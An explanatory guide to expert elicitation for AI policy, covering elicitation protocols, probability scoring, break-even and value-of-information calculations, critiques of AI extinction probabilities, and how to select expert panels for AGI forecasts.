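# Expert elicitation for AI policy: obtaining, checking and using expert probabilities

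## What expert elicitation is and why governments use it

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. Governments use it when they must make a decision before research can supply a number they need, such as how often a reactor core will melt, how many deaths a limit on fine soot will prevent, or how far the sea will rise. Researchers now ask experts on artificial intelligence (AI) similar questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and what it will do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work.

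The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used expert elicitation on air pollution since the late 1970s. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), written by an internal EPA task force, sets five minimum requirements that distinguish the method from less formal kinds of advice. The question must be precise enough that someone who knew everything could answer it without asking what it means. A formal protocol must keep the sessions consistent and guard against known biases of judgement. The organisers must give the experts a summary of the relevant evidence. The experts must then turn their judgements into numbers in a formal session, typically with an independent interviewer. Finally, the output must be quantitative. The task force acknowledges that an exercise can meet all five requirements and still be poor.

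EPA also limits the term to questions of fact. Experts may estimate how many people a pollutant kills, but elected or appointed officials decide how much to spend on preventing those deaths. European practice is similar. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses a definition of elicitation as a systematic, documented and reviewable process for retrieving judgements from groups of experts as probability distributions (Sahlin 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues 2010) defines the term more broadly to include qualitative work, such as asking experts which causal pathways are plausible.

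Experts in an elicitation judge existing evidence rather than produce new data, so their answers will change when the evidence does. Knol and colleagues call the result a temporary summary, which can guide policy until further research comes in. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who has run many such studies on climate, warns officials not to treat elicitation as a cheap substitute for research.

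### Polls, committees and remarks

The organisers of an elicitation pick people who together cover the range of responsible judgement in a field, whereas a pollster needs a representative sample to measure how many people hold each view. The number of panellists who hold a view therefore means little. EPA cites the climate researcher David Keith's caution that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct. If seven of ten panellists expect AGI by 2040, a minister cannot conclude that the probability is 70%.

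Some AI exercises combine the scale of a poll with the probability questions of an elicitation. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times, asks thousands of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences for probabilities, but no interviewer questions each respondent about the reasons behind their answers.

Committees tend to be swayed by the member who talks most, whether or not that member is competent on the problem. Dalkey (1967) reports this in *Delphi*, a review of research on group discussion, and adds that irrelevant talk and pressure to compromise do further damage. Dalkey, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded to advise the US Air Force, also ran a small test. Ten graduate students in two groups of five answered twenty factual questions, half by anonymous questionnaire and half by structured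 discussion. The questionnaire answers were, if anything, somewhat more accurate. The test is weak evidence about expert committees, because it used a few students and almanac questions and found a significant difference on only one measure, but it gives no support to the common assumption that discussing a question must improve the answer.

A single expert's remark usually doesn't answer an agreed question. "Powerful AI is likely soon", for example, doesn't specify the capability, the date or the probability. Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board put numbers on such words, the lowest probabilities they would call "likely" spanned four orders of magnitude, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for "not likely". In an elicitation, each expert gives a number and the reasoning behind it is recorded, so that another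 expert can dispute either.

### What the numbers mean

The probabilities that experts give are subjective. Morgan describes such a probability as a statement of a person's belief, informed by all the formal and informal evidence that person has. An AI researcher who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 is stating a belief, since there are no past arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. The number must still obey the laws of probability, so the same researcher must give an 80% chance to AGI not arriving by 2035 and at least a 20% chance to its arriving by 2040. When there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events, a subjective probability should also converge on the observed frequency.

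When asked about a quantity rather than an event, experts give several points of a probability distribution. Suppose an official planning an electricity grid asks an expert how much power the world's largest AI data centre will be able to draw at the end of 2030. In this invented example, the expert gives a median of 5 gigawatts, meaning that they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below 5. They also give a 5% quantile of 2 gigawatts and a 95% quantile of 12, meaning that they see a 5% probability that the true value is below 2 and a 95% probability that it is below 12. The range from 2 to 12 gigawatts is a 90% credible interval, which the expert believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

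Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often things happen. If the expert gives 90% intervals for a hundred quantities of this kind, such as chip sales and test scores of AI models, about ninety of the intervals should contain the true value. If only sixty do, the expert is overconfident, because the intervals are too narrow for what the expert knows. Informativeness is how narrow the intervals are. A second expert who answers "between 0.1 and 100 gigawatts" will rarely be wrong about the data centre, but that range is too wide to help the grid planner. A fair test of an expert needs to measure both qualities, since anyone can capture more true values by widening the intervals.

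### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of events that either happen or do not is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% that an AI company will release a certain model by June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the company does so, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures, so scores from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

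Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it expects a score of 0.16, but reporting 100% to sound decisive raises that to a worse score of 0.20.

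The score also rewards informativeness. If five of ten yes-or-no questions about AI turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.25. Another forecaster answers 80% on five of the questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 20% on the other five, one of which does. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but averages a better 0.16, because the answers separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

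A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An 80% forecast receives a poor Brier score of 0.64 if the event doesn't happen, even though one in five such forecasts should fail. Average scores over many questions are better evidence, provided that the forecasters answered the same questions, since some sets are easier than others. A forecast about 2040 can't be scored before then unless the event happens sooner, so the long-range AI estimates that policymakers most want are the hardest to check.

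### What governments lacked

RAND ran the first well-known expert elicitation in 1951. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do the United States irreparable damage. No war had provided data on this, but the Air Force still had to plan. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further rounds of anonymous questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and about 360. In this technique, which became known as Delphi, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

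Convergence of that kind is not evidence of accuracy. Dalkey, a RAND researcher, wrote that for questions with no checkable answer, one can report only that opinions converge. As of 1967, he knew of no case in which Delphi had explicitly supported a specific policy decision. Sackman, also at RAND, concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that nobody should use the method until experiments had established its principles as scientifically tenable.

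Nuclear regulators came to expert judgement by a different route. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s engineers had neither usable data nor accepted methods to show it, according to a history by the Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Commission funded a three-year, $3 million study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones, so it drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the equipment failures and human errors that could cause it. Where failure data were missing, the team relied extensively on expert judgement. The *Reactor Safety Study* appeared in 1975. According to the NRC history, its executive summary presented very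 low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain the calculations were. Heavy criticism led the NRC to disavow the summary, and the study regained its standing only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC's next major risk study, in 1990, used a far more formal procedure for questioning experts.

EPA turned to expert elicitation because the law required it to set air standards that protect health with an "adequate margin of safety". That calls for a judgement on how likely harm is at pollution levels that studies have not covered. EPA's first attempt, on ozone in 1977–78, had no formal protocol, and scientists were sceptical of it. A later elicitation, on fine particles, revealed more uncertainty than good data alone had shown. One large epidemiological study implied that a new standard would prevent about 2,500 early deaths in 2020, and another implied about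 5,700. Each study's statistical error covered chance in its own sample, but not doubt about whether the link was causal or whether low doses were harmless. EPA asked twelve experts about those doubts, and reports that their central estimates ran from about 1,200 to 12,700 deaths prevented. It published this spread in its analysis of the standard's benefits.

Climate researchers needed estimates for conditions that nobody has observed. Morgan and colleagues asked climate scientists how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and how likely a major Atlantic current was to collapse. In food safety, the gaps in the evidence were smaller but more numerous. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) says that risk models need values for which empirical evidence is often limited, and that unaided expert judgement of those values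 is often biased. Knol and colleagues describe a Dutch model of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread during chicken processing. Experiments had not measured the model's coefficients and the experts could not estimate them directly, so the organisers asked about quantities the experts knew from their work and calculated the coefficients from the answers.

### Deep uncertainty

In each of these fields, the experts at least shared some tested science. In 2003 comments that EPA quotes, the American Bar Association objected to elicitation where there is no such science, because probabilities derived from guesses risk creating a "false sense of precision". The objection goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he distinguished risk, where calculation or past frequencies give the probabilities, from uncertainty, where each case is too unlike the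 others to give any. The statistician Leonard Savage in effect replied in 1954 by proving that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they held definite probabilities, whatever the subject.

Savage's result concerns one person and does not imply that two consistent people should hold the same probabilities. Public decisions involve many people, who may disagree. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND made this central to their definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They define it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

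Much of AI policy fits this description. There is no settled model of how computing power and research effort turn into capability, or how capability turns into economic and social change. There are few past cases to draw on. Electricity and nuclear weapons are only analogies, and no earlier technology could take over part of the research that improves it. Definitions are disputed, so two experts who give different dates for AGI may have different systems in mind. The technology changes fast enough to make an estimate out of date within a year or two. People also disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of catastrophe, and experts on machine learning cannot settle that for them.

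Ordinary forecasting works well for some questions about AI. For example, the power capacity of next year's data centres depends on permits and orders that analysts can count. But there are no agreed probabilities for questions such as how AGI would affect wages or the risk of war. An elicitation cannot supply them, but it can document how far informed people differ and which assumptions divide them. Analysts can then look for policies that do tolerably well across the whole range of views.

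### The sequence of tasks

EFSA divides the work into initiation, preparation, the elicitation itself and documentation, and EPA's scheme is much the same. In practice, as Knol and colleagues note, organisers often return to earlier steps, for example to reword a question that a trial interview has shown to be ambiguous. For a body commissioning an elicitation on AI, the steps are roughly as follows.

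1. Decide whether to ask. The commissioning body names the decision, checks that the uncertain quantity could change it, and checks that neither existing data nor a cheaper method will do.
2. Choose experts who cover the credible range of views, and record their interests.
3. Write the questions and try them out. Wording matters because of framing effects, changes in answers caused by how a question is put and not by what it asks. Some questions will call for conditional forecasts, probabilities given on the assumption that some other event or policy occurs.
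4. Brief the experts on the evidence and train them in giving probabilities.
5. Draw out the judgements together with the reasons for them, and check each expert's answers for consistency.
6. Test the experts where possible with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, and decide whether to combine several experts' probabilities into one, a step called pooling.
7. Document the procedure and the disagreements, and submit both to peer review.
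8. Carry the results, with their spread, into the decision, and score the forecasts as events settle them.

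## Deciding whether to ask experts at all

An elicitation is worth commissioning only if its answer could change what the commissioning body does. The body should therefore first work out how high the probability of harm must be to justify acting, then ask whether experts could move its own estimate across that threshold.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a government is considering a precaution against an AI-assisted attack on its electricity grid in the next ten years. In this invented case the precaution costs £2 billion, an attack would cost £100 billion, and the precaution would halve the damage. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss, e the fraction of the loss that the precaution removes, and p the probability of an attack. Without the precaution, the expected cost is pL. With it, the expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L. The precaution is the cheaper course when

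C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

The quantity C/(eL) is the break-even probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost. Here it is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. The government does not need to know whether the true probability is 9% or 15%, since it should act in either case.

The other terms matter as much as p. If the precaution removes only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20%. If the loss is £10 trillion instead of £100 billion, it falls to 0.04%. Officials who do this calculation sometimes find that they and their critics disagree more about e than about p. In that case they should question engineers about the precaution rather than AI researchers about the attack. The formula assumes that the government cares only about average cost. A government that especially wants to avoid very large losses should act at a lower probability.

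### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much learning it lowers the expected cost of a decision. Suppose the government thinks that p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. Doing nothing would cost £5.5 billion on average, and taking the precaution would cost 2 + 0.5 × 5.5 = £4.75 billion, so without more information the government takes the precaution. If it could first learn which value was true, it would do nothing at 1%, for an expected cost of £1 billion, and take the precaution at 10%, for an expected cost of £7 billion. Those average £4 billion, so a perfect answer is worth 4.75 − 4 = £0.75 billion.

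Asking experts is worthless if every plausible answer would lead to the same decision, however much the experts disagree. Suppose a government would take a precaution only if the probability were above 4%. If the candidate probabilities were 5% and 10%, it would take the precaution whichever was correct. If they were 0.5% and 3%, it would do nothing either way.

Real panels make mistakes, so suppose this one picks the right value 80% of the time. If it answers "1%", the government should put the probability at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% and do nothing. If it answers "10%", the probability should be 8.2% and the government should act. The expected cost is now £4.45 billion, so the panel is worth £0.3 billion. A panel that is right two-thirds of the time or less is worth nothing here, because even an answer of "1%" would leave the probability at 4% or above.

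Delay also reduces the panel's value. If the panel takes a year to report, and the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the government is unprotected for a tenth of the period. That alone cuts the panel's value from £300 million to under £100 million. Health officials who decide which treatments to fund face the same problem. According to *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, waiting for evidence can deprive patients of a benefit, the law may not allow it, and the evidence may never arrive. Analysts in that field can also use experts' distributions to work out which new study would do most to settle a decision, and how large it should be. An elicitation can be useful for this even when it is too weak to settle the decision.

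### Morgan's conditions

These calculations assume that the panel knows something about the future. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan sets out the conditions under which this is true, which a commissioning body can check before it approaches any experts.

Expert elicitation requires people with predictive knowledge of the topic. Many people know a subject well but can't predict what will happen in it. Morgan grows more doubtful as questions depend less on what science and well-tested models can settle and more on how people and societies behave. Much of AI policy depends heavily on such behaviour. A machine-learning researcher may know how fast AI systems' test scores have risen but have no special insight into how employers or armies will use those systems.

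The organisers must also have used the available research before asking experts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, half of whom put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that most respondents to such surveys probably do no careful risk analysis, and that useful answers require funding research on each risk and benefit. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. That is a good reason to poll researchers' opinions, but it doesn't make their median answer an estimate of the risk.

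Finally, the decision must be due before research could answer the question. Some writers on AI policy think this condition clearly holds. *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern such AI, so they cannot wait until it exists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed starting with laws that require transparency, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, objects that Amodei also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves a legislature little time to pass both sets of laws. Even when a decision cannot wait for research, experts may not know enough to predict the answer.

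The conditions give different results for different questions about AI.

| Question | Do experts have predictive knowledge? | Could research answer it first? | Can the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much power will data centres draw in two years? | Yes, from permits, orders and building times | Mostly; experts can add the likely delays and cancellations | Rarely, since grid connections take years |
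| Does a particular AI model help novices to make a pathogen? | In part | Largely, through controlled trials | Only if the developer can hold back the release |
| How many clerical jobs will AI replace in five years? | Little, since it depends on employers, customers and regulators | In part, from payroll data and studies of use | In part, since retraining schemes can start small |
| When will AI meet a stated definition of AGI? | Some, from trends, but without an accepted model | Not in time | Not for institutions that take years to build |
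| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Nobody has shown any | No | Disputed |

### The argument against extinction probabilities

The best-known case against using expert probabilities in policy is about extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) begin by arguing that a government that restricts people because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to them, whereas someone who quotes odds on a horse race need not give reasons. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would burden companies and users to reduce a speculative future risk.

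Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count past cases, as a motor insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might shift the estimate by only about 20%. Political events are harder to place. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015 had no precedent, though a forecaster could treat it as one more failed negotiation or one more withdrawal from a treaty. For extinction through AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build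 a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also derive a probability from theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. In the nearest equivalents for AI, forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much that is. Even if the assumption and the guess were both right, nobody could infer from them whether people would lose control of such a system.

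The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence on this from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 and which they consider the best exercise of its kind. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The participants' written reasons relied on imagined scenarios rather than quantitative models.

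#### Whether a good record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the forecasters with the best records, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill on an event so unlike an election, and because ordinary scores hardly register errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of every event rarer than that. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster by Brier score with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts.

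The figure follows from the formula for expected scores. If an event's true probability q is below 1%, reporting 1% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.01 − q)², which is at most 0.0001. Only one event in a hundred is that rare, so the average penalty over all questions is about 0.0000003. Chance makes individual scores vary by about a million times as much. Averaging reduces this variation only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the difference takes about a million squared, or a trillion, forecasts.

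The calculation does not support their conclusion that nobody can detect such exaggeration from a record. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the chance variation cancels, and tens of thousands of forecasts would be enough to detect it. A tester can also look at the rare events alone. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and the forecasts are accurate, about five should happen, and there is less than a 1% chance that none will. A few hundred well-chosen questions can therefore expose someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Such a test cannot show that the habit carries over to AI, so the objection about dissimilar events still stands.

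#### Bias and the size of the stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Combining many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to choose a number from the high end. Other biases may push the numbers down, but Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

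The break-even formula shows why they think the numbers are dangerous. When L is the death of billions of people, C/(eL) is so small that even a 1% estimate appears to justify halting AI development. An official who accepts that estimate has made a drastic decision based on a poorly supported number.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies only to public policy and to the present state of the evidence. They do not claim that giving probabilities to unique events is meaningless, and they support forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on a test or its effect on the economy, provided that the outcome is clear. They cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast. But the question defined matching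 human intelligence by performance in university exams, and they think such performance does not even show whether AI can replace workers.

### What they have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to the rest of the formula in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. For example, limiting who may build powerful AI could help contain a superintelligence, but it could also concentrate power and leave many services dependent on one flawed model. If e might be negative, no value of p can settle whether to adopt the policy. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, under a wide range of assumptions. They also recommend more public funding for research and monitoring to reduce the uncertainty. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,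 a later companion piece, warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they again argued for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies may release.

In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give more weight to fast progress. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They propose to measure progress towards this by repeatedly setting AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. An official who accepts their objection to extinction probabilities can therefore still ask experts when such agents will first produce a paper that reviewers accept, and eventually check the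 forecasts against what happened.

### Researchers as witnesses instead of predictors

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that the AI Impacts survey treated its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and unsure researchers' opinions are, and gives respondents no way to say that some other risk matters more. They cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed.

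In summer 2024 the team invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a different kind of survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are valuable for what they reveal about the people steering the technology, not for predicting the future.

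The 3% is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The team warns against reading too much into the results, since people with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to respond, more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and respondents will have understood the terms differently. An official deciding on a precaution also cannot get p, L or e from the survey. The survey is better suited to checking beforehand whether the commissioning body is about to ask about the wrong risk.

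### Replies to the critics

Defenders of forecasting point out that a government cannot avoid probabilities by declining to ask for them. If it rejects the £2 billion precaution but accepts the figures for cost, loss and effectiveness, it is acting as if the chance of an attack were below 4%. Critics of extinction estimates cannot avoid probabilities either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a probability judgement about an event without a reference class. But an implied probability is not evidence that anyone knows the true one. It is useful mainly as a consistency check, because officials must then say whether they accept what their choice implies. If a government refuses a precaution because it thinks the measure is illegitimate, its choice implies nothing about the chance of an attack.

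Numbers also expose disagreements that words hide. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI gave a 25% probability of existential catastrophe and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%, though both might have called the risk "serious". Narayanan and Kapoor respond that officials turn the numbers back into vague words, citing Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who offered a 15% chance of doom as evidence of optimism.

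Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability is too vague because it mixes chance with ignorance. Someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion among the visible faces. But they know only that one face has a star and two do not, so the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. Lohn therefore wants officials to ask also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* raises a similar doubt about climate studies, noting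 that decision theory does not require an expert's knowledge to fit a single set of probabilities.

An official can use Lohn's questions to distinguish an expert who has evidence from one who is guessing, but the questions do not supply the missing evidence. If the answers support any probability from 0.1% to 99.7%, as in one of Lohn's examples, the range includes almost any break-even probability, and the official learns only that more research would be valuable.

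Asking near-term questions is the best reply, because events settle them. Experts gain some credibility when they keep being right and lose it when each year's progress surprises them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones. But a good record of predicting milestones such as test scores is only weak evidence of skill in predicting the outcomes that matter, such as unemployment, and even weaker evidence for extinction.

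### Where each side is stronger

The case for asking experts is strongest when the outcome is well defined, will be known within a few years and depends mainly on things experts can observe, such as data centre construction, the price of computing or AI performance on a specified task. The critics' main arguments barely apply to such questions. The more likely mistake is to hold an elicitation when existing data would be enough.

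On extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument if the proposed policy is costly or restricts people's freedom. The policy's break-even probability may then fall inside the range over which experts disagree, so the choice depends on which experts one believes, and none has a track record that shows whom to believe. If the measure is cheap and would be useful anyway, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, the objection matters little because the government hardly needs the probability. A commissioning body can still ask experts how a catastrophe might happen, what the early signs of each route would be, and how likely those signs are.

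Dates for AGI and effects on employment fall between these cases. Experts have some relevant knowledge, but no accepted model connects it to the outcome. Elicitation is worthwhile for these questions if the decision depends on a range rather than a single figure. For instance, a ministry that needs eight years to reform vocational training would learn little from a median date, but it can learn something useful if most informed people, including the sceptics, see a substantial chance of large changes to office work within that time. The UCL team's criticism applies most strongly here, because a panel made up only of machine learning experts would be answering a question about employment, which is outside its field.

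## Choosing the experts

A panel on AI often needs experts other than machine-learning researchers, who have no special insight into employers or armies. Labour economists have studied how slowly firms adopt new tools and what happens to wages when they do. People who design tests of AI systems know how often systems that score well fail to do as well in real work. Security officials know how armed forces adopt technology. Forecasting is a separate skill, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the AI Impacts survey, that their respondents may lack it.

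### Matching people to the question

Organisers can work out what expertise they need by breaking the question into parts. For example, the number of clerical jobs that AI will replace in five years depends on what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost, how fast employers will adopt them and what the law will allow. Developers and testers know most about capabilities and costs, economists and office managers about adoption, and employment lawyers about the law.

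To study AI's economic effects, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) recruited 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. A narrower question can justify a much smaller panel. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of what would follow if AI automated AI research.

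The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical specialists. Most of them expect AGI-like systems within a few years, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. They are well placed to judge how armed forces would use such systems. Their forecasts of when the systems will arrive matter politically but are weaker evidence about AI development, because the organisers chose the respondents for their work on national security.

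### How many experts, and how varied

The EPA questioned twelve experts about fine particles, whereas AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers. A small panel leaves time for long interviews, but the organisers can't rely on random selection to capture the range of views. If one researcher in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of twelve has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including nobody who holds it. Organisers of small panels should therefore deliberately pick people with different views.

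A larger panel measures average opinion more precisely, but it cannot remove mistakes that the experts share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the error in the average of n answers has a standard deviation of σ√(0.3 + 0.7/n). This is 0.60σ for twelve experts and approaches 0.55σ as the panel grows. A larger panel also doesn't make experts agree. Grace and colleagues' average forecast had a narrower confidence interval in 2023 than in 2022, which they attribute to the larger sample rather than to greater agreement among the experts.

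An expert's profession is a poor guide to their opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which began in June 2025. The institute recruited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers as experts. Across the first three rounds, the forecasts of these four groups differed little, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. Individual experts differed far more. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

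Filling a quota from each profession therefore does not guarantee a range of views. Organisers also need to read what candidates have published and invite people who are known to disagree. Personal recommendations are less useful for this, since people may recommend colleagues who think as they do. LEAP's invitees suggested 172 further people, and the organisers screened them by the panel's other entry criteria or by academic citations, which assess standing in the field but not whether opinions vary.

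### Specialists or superforecasters

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, and they tend to put in more work. Most of those on LEAP had finished a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency in the top 2%. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. Specialists are better at explaining how an outcome might come about and noticing when a question misdescribes the technology.

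In those rounds the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. They disagreed much more about extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Recruitment may explain part of that gap. The effective altruism movement treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, and about 42% of the tournament's experts across all fields had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with only 9% of its superforecasters. Organisers who recruit both kinds of forecaster should report their answers separately, which also lets readers compare their accuracy later.

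### AGI dates from different groups

In LEAP's eighth round (20 April to 11 May 2026), panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, the experts' 75% date was 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

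The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same article gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later round, in June and July 2026, in which panellists answered questions about the benefits of AI but not about the date of AGI.

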